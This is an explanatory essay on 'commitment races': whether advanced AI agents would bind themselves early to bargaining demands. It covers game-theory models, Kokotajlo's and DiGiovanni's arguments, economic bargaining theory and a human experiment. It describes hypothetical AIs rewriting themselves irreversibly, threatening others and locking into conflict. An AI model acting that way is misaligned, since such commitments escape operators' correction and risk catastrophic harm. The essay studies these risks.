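# Would Advanced Agents Race to Commit? The Open Questions That Would Decide

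## What a commitment race is and what the prediction assumes

In a commitment race, two or more bargainers each gain by binding themselves to a demand before learning what the others have committed to. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other parties decide. A bargainer who can no longer back down often gets a better deal, because the other side has to adapt to that commitment. But if both sides see this and bind themselves, their demands may add up to more than there is to share.

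People have long used such tactics in wage disputes and diplomacy. Some researchers now ask whether advanced AI systems would use them too, with worse results. A person who vows never to accept less than half can later change their mind, but a program might be able to rewrite itself so that it never does, and to prove to others that it has made this change. Researchers disagree about whether capable agents would race to do this, and much of the disagreement depends on assumptions that two very simple games illustrate.

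### Why it can pay to be unable to back down

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses face and the other wins. If neither swerves, they crash. The table below shows one possible set of payoffs, with driver A's first in each cell.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
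| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the drivers choose at the same moment, going straight beats swerving only for a driver who thinks the other is more than 90% likely to swerve. The game has one symmetric equilibrium (a pair of identical strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone), in which each driver goes straight 10% of the time and averages −0.1. If A instead pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while B is watching, B has to choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing. B swerves, and A gets 1. A's first-mover advantage, the extra payoff from binding oneself first instead of choosing at the same time as the other, is the difference between 1 and −0.1, or 1.1.

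Losing the wheel helps A only because A can no longer swerve and B knows it. If B doesn't see the wheel go, A is like any other driver who goes straight, and still needs B to swerve nine times in ten.

The Nash demand game, which John Nash studied in 1953, is closer to ordinary bargaining. Two players divide 100. Each names a demand, the smallest share it will accept, without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, both get nothing. The payoff each player gets without a deal, here zero, is called the disagreement outcome.

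Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium of this game, including 50 and 50, 70 and 30, and 99 and 1. A player who expects the other to demand 70 does best by asking for 30, since asking for 31 would bring nothing and asking for 29 would give up a unit. Which split the players reach therefore depends on what each expects the other to demand, and a commitment can fix that expectation. If A binds itself to demanding 80 and B finds out before making its own demand, B's best reply is 20, and A gets 30 more than it would from an even split.

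B can also bind itself to a demand. If both players have bound themselves to 80, their demands add up to 160 and collide, so both get nothing. Compared with a safe 50, a binding demand of 80 breaks even when the chance of a collision is 3 in 8, and a demand of 60 breaks even at 1 in 6. A larger demand is therefore worth making at a higher risk of collision, but it also collides with more of the demands that B might have made.

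### Kokotajlo's argument

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) turned this piece of game theory into a warning about AI. The essay appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Kokotajlo called its contents "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held".

The argument is about agents that Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, a word he uses more narrowly than philosophers usually do. Such an agent chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its actions. It gives no weight to history, even if somebody maliciously arranged the options it faces. Most people, by contrast, will turn down an insulting offer because of how it came about, even when accepting it would leave them better off.

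*The Commitment Races problem* derives two traits of consequentialists from the definition. They are bullies because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating. They are also cowards because they care only about consequences, and giving in to a credible threat usually has better consequences than resisting. In everyday life, reputation keeps both traits in check. For example, a consequentialist child will not give lunch money to a schoolyard bully if that would invite more bullying next week. This restraint fails when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little enough.

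When bullies and cowards interact, whoever commits first can largely control whoever commits later. In Chicken, for example, the first driver to get rid of the steering wheel wins. Similarly, an agent that can do serious harm can extract concessions by threatening to do so, unless the intended victim has already committed never to give in. So even an agent with no wish to exploit anybody has a reason to commit early.

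In this argument, who commits first depends on what each agent knows when it chooses, not on clock time. Each agent submits to whatever commitments it has learned about by then. Suppose A binds itself on Monday and B, who has heard nothing, binds itself on Tuesday. B has not come second, because A's commitment had no influence on B's choice. But if B works out on Sunday, by pure reasoning, what A is going to do on Monday, then B has come second before A has done anything. Thinking hard about a counterpart can therefore put an agent second, which gives a consequentialist a motive to commit before thinking very much.

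The same reasoning explains why Kokotajlo worries about "updateless" agents. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from some earlier standpoint and does not revise it in light of what it learns later. Kokotajlo sees becoming updateless as making a great many commitments at once, all based on whatever the agent knew at the time. The pressure to commit is greatest in what decision theorists call acausal bargaining, where agents that never communicate reason about one another's likely choices. An agent cannot bluff there, because the others are modelling its thoughts.

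These agents would do better as a group if they learned more about the world and each other before committing. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger part of a growing pot or leave it for the other. Both gain if the pot grows for a long time, but each gains by taking it just before the other does. Agents therefore commit sooner than they should, while they still know less than they will later. This is how Kokotajlo answers the objection that a highly intelligent system would never make such a stupid commitment. When it commits, the system may not be highly intelligent yet, or not in the relevant way.

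In Kokotajlo's example of how this could end, two AIs try to protect themselves. Each thinks for a while about game theory, then modifies itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One AI counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other AI uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The two solutions are the same in simple cases like the division of 100 but differ in lopsided ones. Many years later the AIs meet, discover that their standards differ, and are locked into war.

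The argument is persuasive as an account of the incentives facing narrow consequentialists, but it is much less clear how far it applies to other agents. An agent that refuses to reward bullying even when refusing leaves it worse off falls outside the definition, and others have little to gain by threatening it if they know it will refuse. Kokotajlo claimed only that the stakes justified far more thought about prevention, not that advanced AI must fit the definition or that disaster was likely. He also considered the objection that an AI gullible enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would accept other foolish arguments for haste, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hoped this was true but would not count on it.

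### Two successors and a delay

A more recent example needs fewer assumptions. It comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni imagines two AIs disputing a resource. Each can build a successor and lock it into demanding 60%. Each AI can verify the other's lock-in only after a delay, so both may lock in their demands before discovering that they total 120%.

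For this to happen, each AI needs only to think it likely enough that the other is still free to settle for 40%. Neither has to be aggressive by temperament or reason about agents it has never met. In the demand game, where a collision leaves both with nothing and the alternative is a safe 50, the probability has to be above 5 in 6. That threshold would be lower if a collision were less harmful, and higher if it led to a war that left both sides worse off than nothing.

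The verification delay causes the problem. If either AI could confirm the other's commitment the instant it was made, whichever moved later would see a demand of 60% and could take the remaining 40%. With the delay, even an AI that commits a week after the other may be unable to confirm the earlier commitment, just as if both had committed in the same second. This is Kokotajlo's point about clock time again, expressed as a delay that an engineer could measure.

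"Commitment" has a broad meaning in this literature. DiGiovanni counts changes to an agent's values or decision theory, as well as promises about particular deals. DiGiovanni's later essay, *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), adds indirect steps, such as handing future decisions to a successor trained to follow a certain decision theory. The essay divides an encounter into two phases. Before bargaining starts, each agent decides which commitments to make and when, and how much to find out about the other's commitments beforehand. During bargaining, the agents either reach compatible demands or discover that they have locked in incompatible ones. For instance, if one agent demands 50% and the other 70%, they are in conflict even though the first wanted only an even split. DiGiovanni's examples of disputes include how to share computing power, the terms of a legal settlement, and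 what to write into the specification of a successor that two AIs train jointly.

### What it would mean for a race to occur

People who say that AIs will or will not get into commitment races may be talking about whether agents have an incentive to hurry, whether they actually bind themselves early, or whether the resulting commitments conflict. Evidence about one of these questions is often weak evidence about the others.

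An agent with an incentive to commit quickly may not bind itself. It may have no way to do so. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She had good reason to commit to the threat but no means of doing so. An agent may also see the advantage of binding itself and still hold back because it fears a collision or values its reputation.

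Early binding need not lead to a collision. If two agents rush to bind themselves to 50 each, they will divide the 100 without conflict. The same is true if one agent binds itself to 60 and the other learns of this before making its own commitment. If both bind themselves to 45, they waste a tenth of the resource but still avoid a collision.

Collisions can also happen without a race. The two AIs with different ideas of bullying could have adopted them after a century of thought, as long as neither consulted the other. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), explains how AIs might fail to coordinate their demands without using the idea of a race, and remarks that the label brings associations the explanation does not need.

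Some positions that look inconsistent are consistent once the three claims are separated. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but also holds that agents have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's, even when they can make conditional commitments. These views are compatible because the incentive can be real and still rarely lead to disaster.

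Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni are among those who take the danger seriously, though neither regards collisions as inevitable. The best-known doubter is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, who replied to Kokotajlo that races arise only among agents that respond foolishly to a counterpart's commitment. The skeptical paper *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligence could escape the pressure by not simulating its counterpart until it had made its own commitment. Within four days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and then hoped only that the scheme would keep a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

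### The links in the prediction

The prediction that advanced agents will race and collide depends on several separate questions of fact or theory, each of which has an answer.

- **Does binding early pay?** In the two games above it pays handsomely when the other side can still respond. When both sides can bind themselves, or when commitments are costly or sometimes fail, the gain may shrink or vanish.
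- **Does looking first cost anything?** An agent that can learn its counterpart's commitment and then bargain on equally good terms has no reason to commit blindly. There is pressure to hurry only if looking brings a worse deal.
- **Do notions of fairness differ?** If all capable bargainers would arrive at the same split, early commitments to that split do no harm.
- **Do conditional commitments fail?** An agent might commit to demanding 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni points out that a counterpart who sees this escape clause has a reason to demand more, so the agent may prefer to leave it out. A version without this weakness would let agents commit early and still avoid collisions.
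- **Can agents verify commitments, and how fast?** If verification is impossible, a commitment cannot influence anyone and there is little point in making it. If it is instant, the interval in which both sides can bind themselves unawares disappears. The 60% example needs something in between.
- **Do real agents behave this way?** Learning algorithms and language models may or may not take up a binding commitment when someone offers it, and may or may not demand too much when they do.
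- **Does capability help or hurt?** A more capable agent should be better at recognising the trap. It may also be better at binding itself, at proving that it has done so, and at predicting which of its counterparts will give way.

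## When binding demands lead to conflict in bargaining theory

If only one bargainer can bind itself, it clearly benefits from committing early. Economists have spent decades studying the harder case in which both can, and their models predict anything from immediate agreement to almost certain conflict. The predictions differ mostly because economists make different assumptions about how likely a commitment is to hold and how much a bargainer loses by making or abandoning one.

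The economist Thomas Schelling raised the problem in the 1950s. One of his examples is a union that wants a wage of $2 from an employer who will probably counter with $1.60. Before the talks, union officials persuade their members that the firm can afford $2 and that any negotiator who gets much less must be incompetent. The officials would then lose their jobs if they gave way, and the employer knows it. Schelling saw that if both sides did this at the same time, or without knowing of each other's moves, they could end up with incompatible positions. He used no equations. According to Miettinen's survey chapter *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, in Karagözoğlu and Hyndman's collection *Bargaining* (2022), Vincent Crawford first analysed these ideas rigorously in 1982.

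### Crawford's model of commitments that may fail

In Crawford's model, two players announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player chooses whether to stick to its own or back down and take a loss. Neither knows how large this loss will be when it makes its demand. In the simplest version, there is a probability q that the loss is larger than everything at stake, so the player never backs down. Otherwise it loses nothing by backing down.

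In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2011) re-derived Crawford's results in a slightly simpler setting. For every value of q, there is an equilibrium in which the players fail to agree with probability q squared, the chance that both turn out to be stuck. If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

Less reliable commitments would make peace harder to sustain because a player who tries one can usually retreat. This is easiest to see in a variant that Dutta also studied, where both costs become public before anyone decides whether to back down. Suppose two players could take 50 each from 100, and one of them considers demanding 99 instead. With q at 0.3, there is a 21% chance that this player is stuck and the other is free to give in, which brings it 99. There is a 70% chance that it is free itself, and it can then back down and still take 50.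 In the remaining 9% of cases, both are stuck and it gets nothing. The gamble is worth about 56 on average, so the even split doesn't hold. With q at 0.6, the same gamble is worth only about 44, and the even split can hold.

### Ellingsen and Miettinen's result

*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) changes two features of this model. Attempting a commitment has a small cost, c, and chance determines whether the attempt succeeds, so nobody chooses afterwards whether to back down.

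Two players divide an amount set to 1. Each player either attempts to commit to a demand or waits. If no commitment holds, they reach some ordinary settlement, in which a given player gets a share b. If only one commitment holds, the other player takes what that demand leaves. If two incompatible commitments hold, both players get nothing.

Suppose first that commitments never fail. A player gains nothing by committing to b or less, because it could get at least as much by waiting and avoid the cost of committing. Once both players rule out these commitments, only demands above their ordinary shares remain, and any two of these are incompatible. Both players get nothing when their demands are incompatible, however large the demands are, so a player that commits at all might as well demand everything.

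Each player then chooses between demanding everything and waiting, like a driver in Chicken choosing between going straight and swerving. Three outcomes remain possible. In two of them, one player takes everything while the other waits. In the third, both players choose at random and conflict is likely. For example, let b be 0.5 and c be 0.01. A player who demands everything gains 0.5 if the other waits and loses 0.01 whatever the other does, so the two choices are equally good when the other player waits 2% of the time. If both demand everything 98% of the time, conflict occurs in 96% of encounters, and each player's expected payoff is 0.01. Lowering the commitment cost c makes conflict more likely, because demanding everything is then worthwhile even if the other player is less likely to wait. *Disagreement and Authority*, an earlier working paper by Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), concluded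 that the only alternative to costly conflict here was a very unequal relationship in which one party has authority over the other.

The cost of committing matters even when it is tiny. In 2009, Ludovic Renou published work on commitments that are free, permanent and certain to hold, as did Sophie Bade and colleagues. According to Miettinen's chapter, every equilibrium of the original bargaining game remains a possible outcome when players can make such commitments. As in the Nash demand game, two players who both commit to 50 out of 100 have no reason to change their demands. But commitments to 70 and 30 are equally stable, so the result shows only that players can avoid conflict. If committing has any cost, a player who expects the other to commit to 50 would rather wait and get the same 50 for free. But if that player waits, the other wants to commit to more than 50.

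Now suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the other. Player A expects B to attempt to take everything. If A waits, it gets b when B's attempt fails and nothing otherwise, so waiting is worth (1−q)b. If A also demands everything, it gets 1 when its own attempt succeeds and B's fails, which has probability q(1−q). It gets b when both fail, which has probability (1−q)². Before the cost c, attempting therefore beats waiting by

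q(1−q) + (1−q)²b − (1−q)b = q(1−q)(1−b).

The formula holds because A's attempt makes a difference only when it succeeds and B's fails, in which case A gets 1 instead of b.

With infallible commitments this gain is zero. A player who is sure that the other will be bound loses nothing by giving in, so one side could take everything without conflict. Any chance of failure gives the waiting player a reason to attempt commitment too, if the cost of an attempt is low enough. Attempting gains even more against a player who waits, q(1−b) before the cost. Both players therefore attempt to take everything, and this is the only outcome that survives. Both commitments hold, producing conflict, with probability q².

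The table shows what this means when the ordinary settlement is an even split.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (q) | Gain from attempting, before its cost | Chance of conflict | Each player's expected share, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.81 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.010 |

At a q of 0.9, each player gives up a safe 0.5 and ends up expecting 0.095. Neither has made a mistake, because each would do even worse by waiting while the other tries to commit. The players also need little ability to predict each other. They only have to rule out choices that are bad whatever the other does, then those that become bad once the first group is gone. Highly capable agents should manage this easily, so greater intelligence alone doesn't let them avoid this outcome.

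### How much depends on the assumptions

The most alarming rows of the table hold only if an attempt to commit costs less than 0.5% of the amount at stake when q is 0.99, and less than 0.05% when q is 0.999. Miettinen grants that almost perfect commitment power "seems just as unlikely as perfect commitment power".

The model also treats a collision as no worse than giving up everything, but a war between powerful AIs could be much worse. Suppose each player in a collision loses an extra amount d on top of the lost share. The gain from attempting against a player who demands everything is then q(1−q)(1−b) − q²d. At a q of 0.9 with an even ordinary split, this turns negative once d exceeds about 0.056, and a player who expects the other to demand everything does better to wait. That brings back the outcomes in which one side takes all, along with one in which both choose at random whether to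 attempt. If d is 1, which makes the extra loss equal to the whole prize, and attempting in itself barely reduces a player's payoff, each player in the random outcome attempts 37% of the time and they collide in 11% of encounters. An 11% chance of such a war is still terrible, but it is much lower than the 81% chance when both players always attempt.

It also matters that the two commitments succeed or fail independently. The gain comes entirely from cases in which one holds and the other fails. If the two always succeeded or failed together, there would be no such cases, and a player who demanded everything against another doing the same would bear the cost of commitment for nothing. Two copies of one AI system that bind themselves by the same method might be close to this situation.

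Ellingsen and Miettinen also treat q as fixed, so a demand for 99% is as likely to hold as one for 55%. In many real disputes, the demands affect who backs down. Dutta analysed the case in which the loss from backing down can take any value in a range and both sides learn it almost exactly after stating their demands. One of Dutta's examples is the dispute between the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew at first which way public opinion would go. Hazare then drew enormous support, which meant he would have lost a great deal by backing down, and the government gave way.

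In this setting, an extreme demand also makes the opponent more likely to stand firm, because it leaves them so little that backing down is hardly worth the cost. Dutta found that demanding everything could then never be part of an equilibrium. If both sides faced the same uncertain cost, disagreement disappeared. With separate costs, it disappeared if high costs were likely enough, specifically if each cost was at least as likely to exceed any given level as a cost drawn uniformly between zero and the whole amount at stake.

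The players in the 2008 model also attempt their commitments simultaneously. In models by Duozhe Li (2011) and by Bobby Chung and Daniel Wood (2019), which Miettinen reviews, one player sees the other's attempted demand before deciding whether to make its own. The leader then asks for less, so that the follower would lose something if their commitments conflicted. In the example with a q of 0.9, leaving the follower about 6% is enough if the cost of an attempt is negligible. This prevents the conflict, but the deal strongly favors the leader. At a q of 0.5, the leader would have to leave half. The follower must see the exact demand for this to work, but it need not know whether the commitment has become binding.

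### Commitments that agents can revoke

In papers from 1992 and 1996, Abhinay Muthoo modeled commitments that a player can abandon by accepting a known penalty, which grows with the size of the concession. The players reach agreement without losing any of what they are dividing, and a player who faces a larger penalty for conceding gets a larger share. The division matches a version of the Nash bargaining solution that gives more weight to that player.

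Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, extended this kind of model to bargaining that can continue for many rounds. In each round both players state demands, and if these are incompatible, each can stick or concede. The logic holds even in a single round where both get nothing if neither concedes. Suppose a player loses one extra unit for every unit it concedes, and the players are about to divide 100 into 20 and 80. The player due to get 20 could demand 50 instead. It would never back down, because conceding 30 would give it 20 minus a penalty of 30, leaving it 10 below zero. The other player can still concede, since it would get 50 minus a penalty of 30, leaving it with 20. The larger demand therefore works, so a division into 20 and 80 is unstable.

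An even split passes the same test. A player with 50 would have to raise its demand by more than 50 to make its own retreat impossible, but the other player stops giving in once the increase reaches 25. With these costs, any division that gives both players at least a third is stable. If conceding a unit costs nine extra units, the smaller share has to be at least 47. As these costs grow without limit, only one division remains stable, and its shares are in the same ratio as the players' costs of conceding.

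Dutta showed that something similar happens over many rounds, where the players' patience also affects the ratio. As concession costs become very large, the outcome approaches Ehud Kalai's 1977 bargaining solution, which divides the gains in a fixed proportion. This holds for players who never go through with a plan if both would gain by renegotiating it, and such players agree immediately. Without that condition, players can start with extreme demands and gradually soften them, which delays agreement for a limited time.

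Muthoo's model leads to a Nash solution and Dutta's leads to Kalai's, even though players in both models lose something by backing down. This makes Kokotajlo's story of two AIs with different standards of bullying a little more plausible. Each AI could correctly derive its standard from a reasonable model of how commitments work and still disagree with the other.

Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies commitments that hardly ever bind, using the 2015 Greek debt crisis as an example. In May, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras said there was no chance that Greece would give way on pensions and labour law. In July he signed an agreement that crossed almost all of his red lines. His reversal raises the question of why a negotiator would announce red lines that few people believe.

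In Tatur's model, each side makes a demand and can try to commit to it. The attempt takes hold with a small probability, and the other side can't tell whether it has. If both sides are free to compromise and do so, they settle somewhere between the two demands, so the demands shape the final deal. Every equilibrium includes attempts to commit, but the demands are only slightly incompatible, because a large gap would make each side prefer to insist and hope the other gives way. When each attempt has a 5% chance of taking hold and compromise means meeting halfway, each side can demand at most 52.5 out of 100 before insisting becomes more attractive than compromise. They fail to agree only when both attempts take hold, which happens once in 400 encounters. As the chance of being bound falls towards zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, and a side whose attempts take hold more often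 than the other's gets a larger share.

Other commitments expire. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) models two players who take turns making offers while the value of a deal shrinks each round. Before every round, both can commit, at a small cost, to a minimum share for that round alone. They agree immediately, and the player who responds to the first offer gets more than the proposer. The responder commits to rejecting anything less than the most the proposer would give up to avoid waiting. If a deal loses 10% of its value each round, commitments cost almost nothing, and the negotiation could last many rounds, the responder gets about 52.6%. Without commitments, the proposer would get that share.

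Commitments with no fixed end are more troublesome. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that wear off at random, which leads to a war of attrition that delays agreement. Some data on human disputes fit this account. Miettinen cites a 1988 study of American labour disputes by Nicholas Kiefer, who found that a long-running dispute was about as likely to end in the next period as a new one. Randomly decaying commitments would produce this pattern, whereas models based on private information predict that disputes become more likely to end as they go on. But a study of British health insurance claims found that the chance of settlement did rise over time.

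### Larger groups and the choice of who leads

*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023; revised as *Commitment and conflict in unanimity bargaining*, 2025) studies bargaining among three or more parties. In every round, each party can announce a minimum share, and the announcement binds with a fixed probability. A randomly chosen party then proposes a division, and the others vote on it.

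If everyone must consent, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay, and the delay gets worse as the group grows. An equilibrium without delay exists only if the group is small enough and commitments are reliable enough. Similarly, in Crawford's model, peace was possible only when commitments were likely to hold. If even one party's consent is unnecessary, every equilibrium is efficient because the parties agree at once. A party that commits to a large share then risks being left out of the winning coalition, so each party has a reason to demand less. Negotiations between two agents always require unanimity, which makes them the worst case. Several AI systems dividing a resource would face much less danger if most of them could proceed without a holdout, provided the holdout couldn't wreck the agreement from outside.

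Even when both parties can commit, one may be a more natural leader. *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) studies two firms that sell the same product. Each can commit to a quantity early or wait and respond. A firm gains by being the only one to commit, because its rival then produces less, but if both commit to large quantities they flood the market.

Suppose the price starts at 20 and falls by 1 for every unit sold. One firm's cost is 10 per unit and the other's is 8. The table gives their profits, with the high-cost firm's first.

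| | Low-cost firm commits | Low-cost firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| **High-cost firm commits** | −4, 7 | 8, 16 |
| **High-cost firm waits** | 2.25, 24.5 | 7.1, 21.8 |

The game has two stable outcomes, with a different firm leading in each. Van Damme and Hurkens chose between them using risk dominance, a criterion that favours the outcome that is safer for players who don't know which one to expect. In a two-by-two game like this one, the test multiplies the amounts that each player would lose by departing from an outcome alone, and the outcome with the larger product is selected. When the low-cost firm leads, it would lose 2.7 by waiting and the high-cost firm would lose 6.25 by committing, so the product is about 17. When the high-cost firm leads, the product is 8. Risk dominance therefore selects the low-cost firm as leader, and van Damme and Hurkens proved that this remains true when the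 firms can choose any quantity.

This lets both sides escape a race without communicating, as long as they know their relative positions and apply the same test. If the sides are identical, the two products are equal and the test doesn't settle which one leads, so copies of one AI system would need some other difference to decide it.

### What to measure in AI agents

To apply these models to AI agents, researchers would need to know how often a commitment holds when an agent has a strong reason to abandon it. They would need to measure this for demands of different sizes, because an agent that keeps to a demand of 60% in nine cases out of ten may be more or less reliable at 95%. That difference separates Ellingsen and Miettinen's bleak result from Dutta's milder one. Researchers would also need to test agents in pairs to find out whether their commitments fail independently.

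An attempt to commit uses computing power, reduces flexibility and may damage the agent's reputation. These losses, as a fraction of the prize, should be compared with q(1−q)(1−b). Losses of 1% are small enough to lead to conflict at a reliability of 0.9 but too large at 0.99, where a player who expects the other to demand everything would rather wait.

How reversible a commitment is depends on who can undo it, when, and what they give up by doing so. Suppose an AI's operators can cancel a lock-in before bargaining begins, but succeed only one time in ten. The lock-in then holds with probability q = 0.9, and the chance that it will be cancelled gives the other side a reason to try a lock-in of its own. Releasing both agents after their demands collide has a different effect, because they can still reach a deal and may lose only time. But if the operators' intervention is too predictable,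 each agent may be more willing to make an extreme demand.

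## Whether an agent loses by looking before it commits

In most of these economic models, the rules make the players commit at the same moment. With two AI systems, one could often wait instead, find out what the other has committed to, and choose a demand that fits. Whether it loses anything by waiting depends on how the other system treats an agent that has looked before committing.

### DiGiovanni's model and the argument built on it

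In DiGiovanni's two-phase model of AI bargaining, each agent enters negotiations with a program that uses information about the other agent's program to determine what to demand and what to do if talks fail. For example, Alice could adopt a program that demands 100% if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it insists on at least 50% and fights if Bob disagrees.

Negotiation starts once each agent knows which program the other has settled on. Before then, an agent can commit to restrictions on its own program, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. It can also open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments, such as a server run by a third party both agents trust.

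An agent might close a channel to protect itself. Suppose Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she has. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a large demand, which makes sense only if he expects it to influence her. By visibly closing her channel, she can show him that it won't. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky, since Bob might try the same thing.

In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni uses this setting to explain why Bob might not want to look. Suppose Alice has registered her program on the server, and Bob can read it before he chooses his own. Reading it would let him avoid a collision. But Alice has a reason to include a clause that raises her demand if Bob accessed the server first. He probably looked because he wanted to adapt to her demands, and if so, he will probably accept a larger one. Bob can foresee this, so he can either look and expect a worse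 deal, or commit blindly and risk a conflict for the chance of a better one.

Even without the clause, Alice could delay her own commitment, monitor the server, and lock in a high demand as soon as Bob has looked. DiGiovanni makes a similar argument about programs that lower their demands when they detect a conflict.

The model includes only two agents, so it leaves out reputation. An agent that expected to bargain with many others might prefer to be known for not treating them worse if they look before they commit.

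### How often a blind demand has to succeed

Suppose Bob gets 40 out of 100 if he looks first. If he commits blindly to 60, he gets 60 with probability p, and otherwise his demand conflicts with Alice's and he gets nothing. Committing blindly gets him 60p on average, so it beats looking first when p is more than two thirds.

More generally, let L be what looking secures, D the blind demand, and F what Bob gets from a collision. Committing blindly pays when

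p > (L − F) / (D − F).

The table gives this threshold for a blind demand of 60.

| What Bob gets if he looks | Threshold if a collision gives him 0 | Threshold if a collision costs him 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 92% |
| 40 | 67% | 83% |
| 30 | 50% | 75% |
| 20 | 33% | 67% |

In the top row, Alice doesn't penalize Bob for looking. As her penalty grows, Bob needs less confidence to commit blindly. If he can guess how large the penalty is, Alice has to weigh what she gains if he looks against the greater chance that he commits blindly and collides with her.

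Even if Bob isn't greedy, he may do better by committing without looking. If looking would leave him with 40, demanding 50 without looking is worthwhile when the demand succeeds more than 80% of the time.

His chance of success depends on Alice, who may face the same choice. Suppose each agent can either commit blindly to 60 or wait. If only one commits, the other gets 40. If both wait, they split the 100 evenly, and if both commit, they collide and get nothing. This is a version of Chicken. In its symmetric equilibrium, each agent commits blindly 20% of the time, so they collide in only 4% of encounters. But that assumes each knows how often the other commits. If each believes the other commits only 10% of the time, committing blindly seems to be worth 54 and waiting 49, so both commit and they collide every time.

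DiGiovanni doubts that agents would estimate such probabilities well. Bob's past behavior may be a poor guide because the stakes were lower and he has since changed his mind about how others reason. Alice could also ask what she would do in Bob's place, but this works only if they think alike. DiGiovanni expects rational agents to fall into several clusters and to predict accurately only within their own cluster. Alice could improve her estimate by learning more about Bob, but the argument gives her a reason to avoid doing so.

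### An experiment with people who could choose not to look

In *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, Poulsen (2007) tested whether people see the advantage of committing without looking first. In pairs, 254 participants at the University of Copenhagen divided 100 points under the rules of the Nash demand game. Player A always made the first demand. Each participant played 15 periods in the same role, with a randomly chosen partner each time, and earned money for points. After every period, both players learned what the other had demanded.

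There were four versions. In the visible version, B decided in advance whether to see A's demand, and A learned of this decision before making the demand. In the hidden version, B also decided in advance, but A didn't find out until afterwards. In the late version, B decided after A had made a demand. In the fourth version, B had no choice and always saw the demand.

According to game theory, B should look at A's demand before committing only if A can't tell whether B will look. If A knows that B will look, A can demand almost everything, and B does best by taking what remains. If A knows that B won't look, the two are effectively choosing at the same time, and an even split is the natural outcome. If A can't tell, not looking won't change A's demand, so B gains nothing by it.

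| Version | Participants | Share of B players who stayed blind | A's average demand | B's average earnings when blind | B's average earnings when looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 72 | 70.7% | 49.6 if B was blind, 63.3 if B looked | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| Hidden | 44 | 18.2% | 59.9 | 21.4 | 33.7 |
| Late | 64 | 11.2% | 59.5 | 25.9 | 34.6 |
| No choice | 74 | – | 60.2 | – | 34.6 |

People needed time to learn to stay blind. In the visible version, fewer than 40% of B players did so in the first period, but more than 85% did by the end. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, analyzed the same data and estimated that the share rose by 3.5 percentage points per period. Players who had earned more by staying blind were more likely to do it again. In the other two versions with a choice, most players looked from the start. Poulsen suggested that people start out believing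 that information is good, and slowly give up that belief in the visible version.

The formula explains why demanding blind was better than looking in the visible version but worse in the hidden one. In the visible version, looking brought B about 31 points, so a blind demand of 50 had to succeed 62% of the time to do as well. Blind players and their partners reached agreement in 93% of encounters. In the hidden version, looking brought about 34 points and blind players demanded 49 on average, so they had to succeed about 69% of the time. They succeeded only about half the time because A was demanding 60.

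B lost by looking, but much less than the theory predicts. Many B players who were left a small remainder demanded more than that, which gave both players nothing. In the version without a choice, 22% of B players did so when A demanded 65, and 70% did when A demanded 80. A's most profitable demand against a B who had chosen to look was 65, far below the theoretical optimum of 99 or 100. An AI trained to resist unfair offers might also lose only a modest amount by looking.

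The results only weakly support one step of DiGiovanni's argument, in which Alice treats Bob's decision to look as evidence that he will give way. If people reason like this, A players should demand more from a B who chose to look than from a B who had no choice. They demanded slightly more, 63.3 compared with 60.2, and Poulsen explained the difference this way. But Poulsen and Roos found that it was not statistically significant. B's disadvantage came mostly from seeing A's demand, whether or not B had chosen to see it.

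B was still at a disadvantage when A couldn't observe whether B had looked. B no longer had an incentive to stay blind, but A assumed that B would probably look and demanded 60 from everybody. B players who looked in the hidden version earned 12.6 points less than those who visibly stayed blind. Bob would therefore give up some points for a way to prove that he hasn't looked. Alice would have little reason to object, since A's average earnings were about 46 in both cases.

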